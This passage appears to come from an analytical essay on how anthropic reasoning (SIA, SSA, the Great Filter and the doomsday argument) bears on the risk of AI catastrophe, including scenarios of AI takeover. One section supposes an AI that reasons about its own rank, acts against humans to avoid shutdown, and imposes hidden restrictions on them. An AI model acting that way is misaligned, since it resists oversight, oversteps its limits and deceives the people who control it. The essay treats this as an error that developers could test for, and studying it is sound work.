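The result depends heavily on that multiplication. In Olson and Ord's calculation, with γ allowed to go as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and v set at half the speed of light, the probability that q is 0.1 instead of 0.9 rises from 50% to 90% with the multiplication, but to only 50.2% without it. Someone who rejects SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher problem or the trouble with infinite universes can stay close to 50.2%.

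Even on SIA, the shift requires that civilizations could, for all we know, be common enough for expansion to fill a large part of space. At the density Kipping uses, a cube a billion light-years on each side holds about 300,000 galaxies. On that basis, if we knew that fewer than one human-stage civilization arises per 400 million galaxies every ten billion years, most of space would be unoccupied even if all of them expanded at nearly the speed of light. A low q would then make almost no extra room, and the shift would nearly vanish. Biologists are nowhere near establishing such a limit, and because SIA favors high values of γ so strongly, someone who accepts SIA would need very strong evidence to believe the limit holds.

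In *Beware future filters*, written after Grace finished her thesis, Hanson finds SIA more plausible than SSA and takes her result seriously. He still thinks that almost all of the filter is probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, though he says he would not bet our future on it.

You can reasonably end up there if you are unsure whether SIA is the right rule. If you give it a one-in-five chance, and would otherwise leave the expected value of q at 0.5, the two-value example gives 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.44.

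## Whether AI could be what stops other civilizations

A low q is a reason to fear AI only if AI helps keep it low. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that it does, by causing almost every technological civilization to collapse before it can settle a second planet. Bailey (2023) raised the same possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, an essay for the intelligence community.

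### Garrett's proposal

Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early. In this scenario, rival groups first build AI into their weapons and command systems, where the speed of its decisions could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Civilizations that survive this go on to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses its makers. It would no longer need them and might eliminate them as a waste of energy and space, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because the biological parts would be slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

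A civilization spread over several planets could lose one and learn from the disaster, or test dangerous systems somewhere remote. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries. AI can improve almost without physical constraints, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harsh conditions of space. If every civilization develops superintelligence before it can settle other planets, each one falls silent about 100 to 200 years after it starts transmitting.

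Garrett puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 per year. For the combined chance that a suitable planet develops life, intelligence and technology, he also takes 0.1, an optimistic value of the kind astronomers often use and biologists put many orders of magnitude lower. The number of civilizations transmitting in the galaxy at any one time is then

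N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

which is one or two. With so few in the whole galaxy, and with telescopes that see only a small patch of sky at once, it's no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because Garrett derives the lifetime from the scenario rather than from observation. If the biological factors multiply to one in a million instead of one in ten, the galaxy would contain only one civilization at a time even if each lasted ten million years.

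The proposal also has trouble explaining why no civilization has spread across the galaxy. On Garrett's figures, a new civilization appears somewhere in the galaxy every hundred years, which would produce 100 million of them in ten billion years. Short lifetimes explain why we don't hear any of them now, but for none to have ever spread, all 100 million must have failed to do so, and so must all of their machines. Garrett writes that a civilization of machines would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilizations as a further sign of a filter, but an AI that had killed its makers would be an obvious candidate to build such a civilization.

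### Why an expanding AI doesn't explain the silence

Robin Hanson and Katja Grace both made this objection years before Garrett wrote, Hanson in passing and Grace more fully. An AI from Earth that expanded into space would have passed the entire Great Filter, even if the outcome was terrible for humans. Since we see no other expanding AI or civilization, it would be the first in roughly the whole region whose light has had time to reach us, and the entire filter would have to be in our past.

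Evidence for a late filter is therefore evidence against this kind of AI. Grace concludes that SIA makes an AI explosion less likely by a factor equal to the extra early filtering that the explosion requires. Under SSA, the answer depends on whether AIs belong to our reference class. On her view, the Great Filter should make us less confident both that our descendants will fill the galaxy with something good and that a hostile machine will fill it with something terrible.

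Worried people often believe both that the filter lies ahead of us and that an expanding AI will kill us, but Gregory Lewis's essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) points out that these beliefs are in tension. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect such an AI to kill us, because the many civilizations that reached our stage evidently didn't build one. If you are confident that such an AI will kill us, you should think most of the filter lies behind us, since other civilizations at our stage would probably have built one too.

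None of this means AI is safe. Lewis allows that a planet might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and that such life might then have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never arises, but we would still have a nine in ten chance of not surviving superintelligence.

Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that if a late filter and an expanding AI can't both be real dangers, convincing evidence for both may be better news than convincing evidence for one. This can happen when the second warning discredits the first. For example, an institute might warn only of real dangers or warn of every danger it studies, and we don't know which. If it warns about a late filter but says an expanding AI is no threat, we know that it is reliable and that the late filter is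 a real danger. If it warns about both, it must warn about everything it studies, because both dangers can't be real, and we can return to what we believed before. The argument requires the two dangers to exclude each other, which they do only if the AI expands.

All of this assumes that we would see an expanding AI before it arrived. A commenter on Lewis's essay objects that an AI spreading at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about a hundred years after its own light does, so hardly anyone would see one coming. The objection seems right, since under the formula from Olson's model, 1 − v³, someone who accepts SIA should expect only a 0.3% chance of having such a civilization in view.

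Another commenter replies that an AI like this would have prevented our existence as surely as it would have affected what we see. If such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and most civilizations that see an empty sky would have arisen much earlier than we did. So even though fast expansion makes telescopes nearly useless, our existence at this date, in a place nobody has taken, is still evidence. Under SIA, it counts heavily against expanding AIs. Under SSA, its effect depends on whether 13.8 billion years is late or early for a civilization to appear, which the dispute over hard steps leaves open.

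### Four possible futures

The objection covers only AIs that expand, so we need to separate them from the rest. Consider four hypotheses about what usually happens to civilizations at our stage:

- A, controlled expansion: they keep control of their AI and spread through space.
- B, expanding takeover: AI destroys or permanently disempowers its makers and then spreads through space.
- C, AI catastrophe without expansion: AI brings about a permanent collapse, or takes permanent control and stays home.
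- D, no expansion for other reasons: they stay home by choice, can't travel, or die of something else.

An AI catastrophe, as defined at the start, is B or C.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let q be 1 under A and B, and 0.01 under C and D, so that one civilization in a hundred gets through even where failure is usual. SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by 1/q, because civilizations that rarely expand leave more room for others like ours. A and B therefore get a weight of 1, and C and D a weight of 100. Suppose also that our own future will follow the usual pattern. (If AI is dangerous here only because our own laboratories are unusually reckless, the danger gets no extra weight, for the same reason that a comet headed for Earth doesn't.)

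Since A and B have the same weight, the odds between them don't change. Someone who began by thinking controlled expansion six times as likely as an expanding takeover should still think so. Neither the silence nor SIA bears on whether humans would keep control of an AI capable of spreading through the galaxy, which is much of the worry about superintelligence. There is a small exception if the two outcomes differ in speed. If humans in control would expand at half the speed of a runaway AI, SIA's division by v³ favors control by a factor of eight, though a perfect survey that found nothing would cancel this advantage.

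The total probability of AI catastrophe can still move a long way. Here are three people who all begin at 15%:

| Starting probabilities (A, B, C, D) | A afterward | B afterward | C afterward | D afterward | AI catastrophe afterward (B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 5%, 25% | 2% | 0.3% | 16% | 81% | about 17% |
| 80%, 5%, 10%, 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 63% | 32% | about 63% |
| 60%, 14.5%, 0.5%, 25% | 2% | 0.6% | 2% | 95% | about 2.5% |

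In the first row, the weighted values are 0.60, 0.10, 5 and 25, which add up to 30.7. The two AI catastrophes account for 5.1 of this, or about 17%.

The weighting leaves A and B with almost no probability, so the probability of AI catastrophe is close to C/(C + D). This is the probability you would give it if you learned that civilizations usually don't expand, and for the three people it is 17%, 67% and 2%. If you learned that civilizations usually do expand, you would use B/(A + B), which is 14%, 6% and 19%. SIA shifts belief from worlds where civilizations usually expand to worlds where they usually don't, so it raises the estimate of AI risk exactly when C/(C + D) is larger than B/(A + B).

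The first person thinks AI is about equally dangerous in both kinds of world, so the shift hardly matters. This view is natural for someone who suspects that travel between the stars is too hard, since that would have little effect on what AI does on its home planet. The second person believes that AI is the most likely reason for a civilization not to expand. The third thinks that any AI able to cause a catastrophe would almost certainly go on to expand, so where expansion is rare, AI rarely becomes that capable. Someone who estimates AI risk at 15% could hold any of these views.

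The result also depends on which obstacle stops civilizations more reliably. Suppose the first person decides that one civilization in ten gets through under D, rather than one in a hundred. The weight of D falls from 100 to 10, and the probability of AI catastrophe rises to 62%. If D stays at one in a hundred and one in ten gets through under C, the probability falls to 2.3%. Nobody has any data on how many civilizations get through in either case.

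For people who reject SIA, the shift is much smaller. Suppose the second person, who moved the most, spreads their belief about p over a hundred orders of magnitude and updates on the silence in the ordinary way. An empty sky is then about 80% likely if q is 0.01 and 78% likely if q is 1, so their probability of AI catastrophe rises from 15% to about 15.2%.

### What could make AI catastrophe without expansion common

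*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports the argument that a filter can't explain the silence if it acts only after a civilization has built self-copying probes, because the probes would carry on whatever happened to that civilization. The paper adds that the probes would need AI to function.

So under C, the AI has to be powerful enough to ruin a civilization permanently, yet be unable or unwilling to leave. Superintelligence is a poor candidate because a system that could exterminate its makers and keep itself running afterward could probably also manage mines, factories and launch sites. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets. His first stage is a more plausible filter, because a war fought with weaker AI might leave nothing behind that could expand.

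Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, shows how quickly a steady danger of this kind could thin out civilizations. Let E be the number of people, groups or governments able to end their civilization, and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability of surviving for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Half of all civilizations are then gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos is mainly concerned with engineered pathogens, and estimates E from the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques within eight years. If each of them had one chance in ten million per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be 39 years. Survival falls exponentially, so after 80 times the median, or about 3,100 years, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left,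 which is more than enough loss to explain an empty sky.

In this model, Sotos would count machine intelligences in E if they controlled the means to end civilization. AI could also increase E by helping people build weapons they couldn't have built alone. The machines might not outlast their makers. Sotos suggests that networked machine intelligences could be easier to wipe out than living things, because designed software would probably vary less than evolved organisms.

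The model's weak point is its assumption that E and P stay the same for thousands of years on every planet. Sotos concedes that this is unlikely in a real civilization, and that better defenses could make E much smaller. Differences between civilizations matter even more. If one civilization in a million finds a reliable defense and reduces its danger to zero, that fraction survives indefinitely, even though all the others eventually disappear. A short median lifetime therefore produces a filter of 10²⁴ only if there are practically no exceptions.

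AI might instead wreck the institutions that a civilization depends on, for example by making it impossible to agree on facts or enforce laws. But a collapse that ends in recovery, like the fall of Rome, doesn't explain the silence. If fallen civilizations each had a 1% chance of recovering in every 10,000 years, more than 99.99% of them would recover within ten million years. They might build AI and collapse again, but this would prevent expansion only if they collapsed every time.

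The remaining possibility is an AI that takes over and has no reason to spread into space. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI gains control of its own reward signal and cares about nothing else. We would see no trace of such an AI from Earth. But it might still seek more resources to protect the signal, and even a small risk of losing it could be a reason to expand.

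The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue more generally that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection, and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all." *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes and disputes this passage. Their argument shows only that AI could refrain from expanding. If there are many AIs with different aims, those that make more copies of themselves will become more numerous, which is natural selection. The argument is stronger if a single AI controls each civilization and prevents rivals from appearing.

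In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) projects that if human fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, only about 10,000 people will remain by the year 3000. He thinks other intelligent species would decline in the same way once they had medicine and contraception. In his view, AI would take over their work but never become conscious, so it would remain a tool and stop operating after its makers died out. He also infers from the silent sky that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe.

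Neither direction of the inference is convincing. A machine could mine, build and copy itself without being conscious, just as bacteria presumably spread without consciousness. The reverse inference also assumes that many civilizations have existed to build such machines, which is in doubt. As for the population decline, any small group that kept having larger families would eventually make up most of the population. In any case, this scenario is a version of D, in which AI is present but doesn't kill anyone.

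### Would a rational AI stay home?

In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published an article in Russian that offers another reason AI might not spread into space. Sergey Ivliev summarizes and criticizes it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov argues that civilizations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more of their strategic decisions to AI, and those decisions become more rational. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational adviser will recommend against it, and the civilization won't expand.

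This "rationality filter" need not involve a catastrophe. A civilization that follows good advice but could still overrule it is a case of D. If its members can never take back the power they have handed over, it is a case of C, even if they live comfortably. An outside observer would see an empty sky in both cases.

Ivliev agrees that AI might put an end to flags and heroic voyages but denies that it would put an end to expansion. What is rational depends on your goals, and several common goals favor sending something out. A civilization might want a backup in case of disaster, a safe place for its knowledge, or a closer look at planets with life. He expresses the case for backups as

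p × V > c

where p is the probability, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving and preserving its knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget.

Sending probes to other stars could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about half a day. Launching one per year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for every star system within 100 light-years. Ivliev guesses that humanity might be 50 to 200 years from having the necessary industry, meaning factories in space that AI can run, repair and extend without regular help from Earth.

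The inequality leaves out some reasons for refusing. A backup is worth having only if it preserves what its makers care about. Over millions of years, a distant copy might change its aims and return as a rival. A fuller version would be

p × V × (share of the value saved) > c + (expected harm from backups that go wrong)

An AI that was much more afraid of rivals than of accidents could decide to stay home even if sending probes took no resources. Ivliev answers that such an AI could send probes that copy themselves only a limited number of times, or not at all. It would refuse even those only if it judged every possible kind of outpost more dangerous than useful.

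Ivliev doesn't need to show that every AI would leave backups. If a few civilizations in a million do, one of them could spread quiet probes across a large part of the galaxy in about ten million years. So Popov may well be right about many AIs, or even most, without having explained the silence. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* draws an uncomfortable implication from Ivliev's argument. If backups take few resources and nobody has left one near us, then either we are among the first to get this far or it is very hard to get from our stage to one where we could leave them.

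A third possibility is that the probes are here and we haven't noticed them. Ivliev thinks this unlikely as a general explanation, because every old civilization would have to stay hidden. But it complicates the argument that silence counts against expanding AIs. That argument and the weight of 1 for outcome B assume that expansion is conspicuous or leaves no room for people like us. A quiet AI could disempower its makers, send small probes everywhere and leave planets like Earth alone. SIA would then give it the same high weight as an AI that never expanded. In the third row of the table, if a tenth of the probability of B belongs to such AIs and gets a weight of 100, the final probability of AI catastrophe is about 7.5% instead of 2.5%.

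### Could one outcome hold almost everywhere?

Every explanation that puts most of the filter ahead of us requires nearly all civilizations to end up the same way. On Garrett's optimistic figures, even one exception in a million would have produced 100 expanding civilizations in our galaxy alone. His reasons for expecting uniformity are that rivalry between groups is probably common wherever intelligence evolves, and that all civilizations will probably misjudge how much AI is going to change. But species would still differ in how many rivals they had, how quickly they developed AI and how well they cooperated, and it would be surprising if these differences never changed the outcome.

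AI could be a grave danger to civilizations without accounting for the whole filter. If it ruined 99% of them, humanity's odds of survival would be very poor, yet the sky could look almost the same as it would if AI ruined none.

SIA, however, gives the most weight to whichever explanation allows the fewest exceptions, and a law of physics allows fewer than political habits or engineering flaws do. If no technology can settle other star systems, q is zero for every civilization. SIA may move most of a person's belief to this explanation even if they gave it only a modest probability beforehand. AI could still kill or disempower people in such a universe, but its inability to settle other star systems wouldn't be evidence of how often that happens. An analyst who had estimated the danger at 15% by studying AI directly would therefore have little reason to change the figure.

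## Humanity's birth rank and the doomsday argument

The doomsday argument starts from how many people were born before you and concludes that the total number of humans who will ever live is probably much smaller than the ordinary evidence suggests. It requires no astronomical observations or assumptions about life elsewhere. According to Ćirković, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and John Leslie first published it in 1989. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002) reports that most people who hear it think there must be something wrong with it, while a small minority think it is obviously right.

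### The argument from birth rank

Philosophers usually suppose that 60 or 70 billion people have been born so far. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer estimate of 120 billion. The number depends partly on which prehistoric ancestors count as human. A round figure of 10¹¹ is precise enough here, because the argument gives the same result for any rank below both of the totals it compares.

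Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 2 × 10¹¹, because humanity dies out or dwindles fairly soon, or 2 × 10¹⁴, because it lasts a very long time. You were born about halfway through in the first case, while 99.95% of all humans will come after you in the second. Under SSA, the chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 2 × 10¹¹ if the total is small and 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴ if it is large, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of the smaller total.

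If your prior for the small total was 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which is a probability of about 99%. A prior of one in a thousand would rise to 50%, and a prior of one in a million to only 0.1%. Leslie stressed that the argument raises the probability that doom is near but doesn't show that it is. He hoped the higher probability would persuade people to reduce the dangers.

### Gott's intervals

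The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version of the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he explains that the idea came from a holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He had no special reason to be there early or late in its life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half. If so, it would last for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down 20 years later.

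Gott is 95% confident that we are observing a thing during the middle 95% of its lifetime, which would make its future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so by this reasoning it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Carter and Leslie count people, whereas Gott usually counts years. Most humans so far have lived in the crowded recent part of history, so a random human is not at a random date. Bostrom converts Gott's rule to births and, with 60 billion so far, gets between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion still to come. More importantly, Gott's original version, unlike Carter and Leslie's, has no prior. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has packed a truck with explosives and plans to destroy Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to use Gott's rule to predict how much longer Stonehenge will last from the nearly 4,000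 years it has stood.

Gott later added a prior in which the lifetime is equally likely to have any order of magnitude. Applied to births, this gives a simple formula. If k people have been born so far, the probability that the total will exceed x is

P(total > x) = k/x

With k at 120 billion, there is an even chance that the total will exceed 240 billion and a 5% chance that it will exceed 2.4 trillion. This is much less alarming than the 99% above, which came from considering only two possible totals, one a thousand times the other. At the 2022 rate of about 135 million births a year, another 120 billion would take nearly 900 years.

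Olum objects that nobody really has this prior. Gott proposed cutting it off at 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, but then the Berlin Wall, when new, would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000. Gott also ignored a selection effect, which is that longer-lasting phenomena are more likely to be going on when you happen to look. For example, if you find a radioactive atom in your laboratory and learn its age, Gott's rule makes you expect it to decay sooner than physics predicts. Accounting for the selection effect restores the correct prediction, and you learn from the atom's age only that it has lasted at least that long.

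Gott's predictions have nevertheless done well. On the day his paper came out, he applied the rule to all 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their predicted ranges. But the top of each range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so a prediction is unlikely to be wrong. Olum checked 20 years of Broadway records and found that Gott's two mistakes partly cancel for shows that have been running for a while, but not for new shows. By Gott's rule, a show that has been open for four days has a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days, but in the records the figure is 78%.

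### How SIA cancels the argument

Olum makes the same correction to the Carter–Leslie argument. Under SIA, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of people that hypothesis implies, then account for your birth rank.

| | Small total (2 × 10¹¹) | Large total (2 × 10¹⁴) | Probability of the small total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Multiplied by the total number of people | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 0.01% |
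| Multiplied by the chance of having your rank (1/total) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The probability returns to exactly 10%, or whatever other prior you started with, because exactly one human has your rank whichever total is correct.

The correction was uncontroversial for atoms because both kinds exist and you come across one of them. Only one of the two totals for humanity is actual, and the other is merely possible. Olum argues that this shouldn't matter. Suppose a coin decides whether an experimenter needs ten subjects or a thousand. Being picked at random from a large pool is evidence that she needed a thousand, but being picked is not evidence of this if she had promised you a place either way. She can't have promised everyone a place, so supporters of the doomsday argument have to treat themselves as special. SSA also has an odd discontinuity. Suppose God will create ten billion people if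 a coin lands tails and some smaller number if it lands heads. Under SSA, you should give heads a probability of 1/2 if the smaller number is a million, a hundred or one, but a probability of zero if heads means that nobody is created.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, accept that the cancellation is exact but deny that it is a good reason to adopt SIA. Their main objection is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Olum had replied that we should perhaps give very large universes a lower prior, in proportion to their size, which would cancel the advantage SIA gives them. Bostrom and Ćirković respond with two theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion on how densely observers fill it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 that an experiment will favor the crowded theory, and loses.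 The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, but the philosopher still thinks the other theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and makes the same bet again.

This is a good reply to Olum's proposal about size, but less clearly a good one to SIA, because Neal's plasma minds reached SIA's answer about density from ordinary evidence.

Rejecting SIA doesn't commit you to the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both. They think a reference class can change with what a person knows at a given moment, so nobody has to use the class of all humans. If yours contains only people who know, as you do, that they are roughly the 10¹¹th human, it has the same members under both totals, and your rank favors neither. They therefore call the doomsday argument inconclusive. An analyst can reasonably accept that conclusion, though someone who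 finds the class of all humans natural has no decisive reason to give it up.

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) argues that a reformulated version of the argument survives under both rules. It averages over the ways observers might be distributed through space, so a preference for more observers in total does not raise the expected number here. Simpson estimates a global catastrophic risk of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. Gott's rule gives a similar figure. By the formula above, the chance that any one birth is the last is about 1 divided by the number of births so far. At 135 million births a year, the annual risk is about 0.2% if there have been 60 or 70 billion births, and about 0.1% if there have been 120 billion. But if SIA means counting the people in exactly your situation, every hypothesis includes one human of your birth rank, so any shift toward a small total has to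 come from the prior.

Andreas Mogensen has tried another way to avoid the cancellation, using our apparent importance instead of our earliness. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he agrees that other evidence usually balances our earliness. But people alive now also seem to have unusual influence over the whole future, which would be less surprising if there were not much future to influence. This starting point is weaker than birth rank because influence is much harder to measure than births.

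### How strong the evidence is

Brewer and colleagues reject SIA too, but they keep the doomsday argument. They again apply full indexical conditioning to Alice, whose birth rank k is now one of the things she knows about herself. If the total N is at least k, there is one place in the sequence where she could be, and the probability that the person in it is Alice is some tiny number ε. The probability of selecting her is then 1/N, so the likelihood, which is the product of the two, is

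ε/N if N ≥ k, and 0 otherwise

This agrees with SSA. They see no place for SIA's factor of N. Leaving Alice's rank out of her description would introduce that factor, because she could then be in any of N positions, but learning her rank would add another factor of 1/N and cancel it.

They then repeat the calculation for the genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct relatives. The likelihood is again 1 divided by the total number of members, here of the genus, so Alice can run two overlapping doomsday arguments at once. Her birth rank is higher in the genus, which makes the forecast for the genus more optimistic, and it would be higher still among all mammals or all animals.

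Brewer and colleagues describe the evidence as mild. That is fair when the totals being compared are close together, since doubling the total only halves its likelihood. But the evidence against a larger total gets stronger as that total grows. Compared with a future in which humanity fills the galaxy with 10²⁰ people, a total of 2 × 10¹¹ is favored by a likelihood ratio of 500 million.

Neal objects that the rule would lead some people to strange conclusions. If Alice learned that she was the last human alive, she could number everyone backwards from herself and infer that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this inference but say it would hardly affect her beliefs, because she would know much more about the past than we know about the future. Their reply shows that the rule would do her little harm, but it doesn't explain why being last should be evidence about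 the past.

### No cause and no date

Even if the doomsday argument is sound, a small total number of births doesn't have to mean extinction. Spears and colleagues calculate what would happen if birth rates stayed below the level needed to replace each generation, as they already are in countries with about two-thirds of the world's population. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020, only about 26 billion more people would be born, and four-fifths of all births would already have happened. At East Asia's rate of 1.2, fewer than a billion people would be alive by 2340. In every such scenario they consider, the total number of humans ever born would stay below about 150 billion without any catastrophe. They don't forecast that birth rates will stay low.

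The argument raises the probability of every cause of a small total by the same factor, so it doesn't change how likely these causes are relative to one another. How much it raises the risk from AI therefore depends on what else you think might keep the total small. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 2% from AI and 3% from other causes, but disagree about birth rates. They compare a total of 2 × 10¹¹ with one of 2 × 10¹⁴, as before.

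| | Low birth rates keep the total small | Large total | Extinction by AI, before | Extinction by AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5% | 90% | 2% | 20% |
| Second person | 50% | 45% | 2% | 3.6% |

The second person already expected a small total for a harmless reason, so their estimate of the danger from AI hardly changes. If AI took permanent control but left large numbers of humans alive, the total would be large, so the argument would count against that outcome.

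A small total number of births also doesn't imply a date for extinction. If births continue at the present rate, humanity will reach 200 billion in about 600 years, but a much smaller population could take many thousands. The argument is especially poor at identifying dangers in the next few years. If a catastrophe ended humanity about seven years from now, the total would be roughly 121 billion. Your birth rank is only 1.65 times as likely on that total as on 200 billion, so it is weak evidence for extinction this decade over extinction in six centuries. Bostrom gives the example of a population that levels off at 12 billion, with people living to 80. Humanity would then have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years. That calculation assumes 60 billion births so far, and using 120 billion would double the time.

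### Whether AIs count

The total could also be small because something else replaces humans. Bostrom notes that if our descendants become "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class, the argument implies only that the change will probably come before many more humans have lived. The same applies to AIs, so what SSA implies about AI depends on whether AIs are in our reference class.

The four outcomes from the previous discussion of AI show how much depends on this. Suppose that controlled expansion (A) leads to 2 × 10¹⁴ humans. Expanding takeover (B) ends humanity at 2 × 10¹¹ and produces 2 × 10¹⁴ AIs. AI catastrophe without expansion (C) and no expansion for other reasons (D) both leave a total of 2 × 10¹¹ humans and few AIs. The starting probabilities are 60%, 10%, 5% and 25%, so the risk of AI catastrophe, B plus C, begins at 15%. Taking account of birth rank alone, and setting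 the empty sky aside, gives:

| Rule and reference class | A | B | C | D | AI catastrophe (B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, humans only | 0.1% | 25% | 12% | 62% | 37% |
| SSA, humans and AIs | 0.2% | 0.03% | 17% | 83% | 17% |
| SIA | 60% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 15% |

If AIs don't count, an AI takeover explains your early rank as well as extinction does, and it becomes far more likely than controlled expansion. If they do count, you would be as unusually early in a universe full of AIs as in one full of humans, so SSA makes both less likely, whether or not the AIs are friendly. Gott reasoned this way in 1997, when he wrote that anyone who expects a new technology to give us a billion-year future should ask why they are not already an intelligent machine.

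Leslie thought the choice of reference class might not matter much for the next few centuries, because he saw little chance of machines that people would want to call human. Bostrom replied that many people in the field expected machines with human-level thought by 2050. Leslie also suggested that you may choose the class to suit your question, just as someone drawing colored balls from an urn can ask about the red ones alone or the red and pink ones together.

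Bostrom has a convincing example against counting only humans. Someone with hemophilia wonders whether gene therapy will eliminate the condition. If they count only people with hemophilia, a cure would make their rank less surprising, so by this reasoning they should think a cure more likely than their doctors do. Hardly anyone would accept that having the condition is evidence that it will disappear. A human who counts only humans and concludes that AIs will probably replace them is making the same inference.

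Including AIs avoids this mistake but makes observers hard to count. A single AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, and nobody has a principle for deciding whether they count as one observer or thousands. Brewer and colleagues think a reference class need not involve consciousness, since you could use the same method to learn about rocks from one rock. If they are right, we don't need to know which AIs are conscious, but we still don't know how to count them.

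### An AI that considers its own rank

An AI could apply the doomsday argument to itself. If it counted only AIs and used Gott's rule, it would conclude that there was an even chance that fewer AIs would be made in the future than in the past. If the total number made were doubling every year, this would mean an even chance that production would stop within a year. AIs made after each later doubling would reach the same conclusion. Every generation but the last would be wrong, but if production did eventually stop, about half of all AIs would belong to the last doubling, so the rule would work well for many of them.

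An AI that believed this argument might act dangerously. If it wanted to keep running, it might expect humans to shut it down soon and act against them first, or see other AIs as competitors for a limited number of places. If it counted humans as well as AIs, it might expect both to come to an end. Even if it cared about people, it might then impose drastic restrictions to protect them from a danger for which it had no other evidence, and hide its reasons to avoid alarming anyone.

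For any of this to happen, an AI would have to accept SSA, choose a suitable reference class and trust the result enough to act on it. Under SIA, its rank would give it no reason for alarm. The scenario describes a mistake that developers could test for, and is not evidence that other civilizations or ours will fail. It also gives a reason to doubt narrow reference classes. A human who counts only humans should expect AIs to take over, while an AI that counts only AIs should expect few more AIs to exist, even if both have the same information about the world.

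### Joining the argument to the Great Filter

Grace's two-dimensional version replaces humanity's total population with that of the universe. SSA favors worlds in which a large share of the reference class is in your situation, either because few people are in other situations or because many are in yours. In the original argument, only the number of people who come later varies, since exactly one human has your rank in every world. With the Great Filter, the number of people at our own stage varies too, which is why SIA doesn't cancel the argument.

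One possible world has one human-stage civilization and another has three. In each, exactly one civilization expands, and its later population equals that of one civilization at our stage. People at our stage make up half of everyone in the first world and three-quarters in the second, so SSA favors the second by 1.5 to 1. SIA favors it by 3 to 1, because three times as many people are in our position. SIA therefore strengthens the shift toward the second world, which is Grace's late-filter argument again.

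Under SSA, a little algebra shows what the extra dimension contributes. Let there be M human-stage civilizations with equal populations, and let each one that expands go on to have R times as many people. The share of everyone who lives at the human stage is

M/(M + q × M × R) = 1/(1 + qR)

The number of civilizations cancels out, so the result depends only on q and R. If q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and R is 1,000, the probability that q is 0.1 rises from 50% to 90%, the same figure as under SIA in Olson and Ord's model. If R is 1, the probability rises only to 63%, and if later people are outside the reference class, it stays at 50%. This fits Grace's finding that the result under SSA depends on the parameters.

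The two-dimensional version answers one objection to the original argument. Suppose you knew that a tenth of all civilizations end at 2 × 10¹¹ people and the rest reach 2 × 10¹⁴. A tenth of all the people who are the 10¹¹th of their species would then live in a short-lived one. Even under SSA with everyone in the reference class, your rank would leave the probability of a small total at 10%. But this holds only if you know the proportions. If you don't know q, and it has the same value everywhere, your early position is still evidence that q is low.

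Otherwise it adds nothing to the two arguments. Under SSA it uses the same fact as the original, that you live before any large later population, and under SIA it is the late-filter argument. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of q for either reason would count the same evidence twice by lowering it again.

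## Whether humanity's survival so far shows that risks are low

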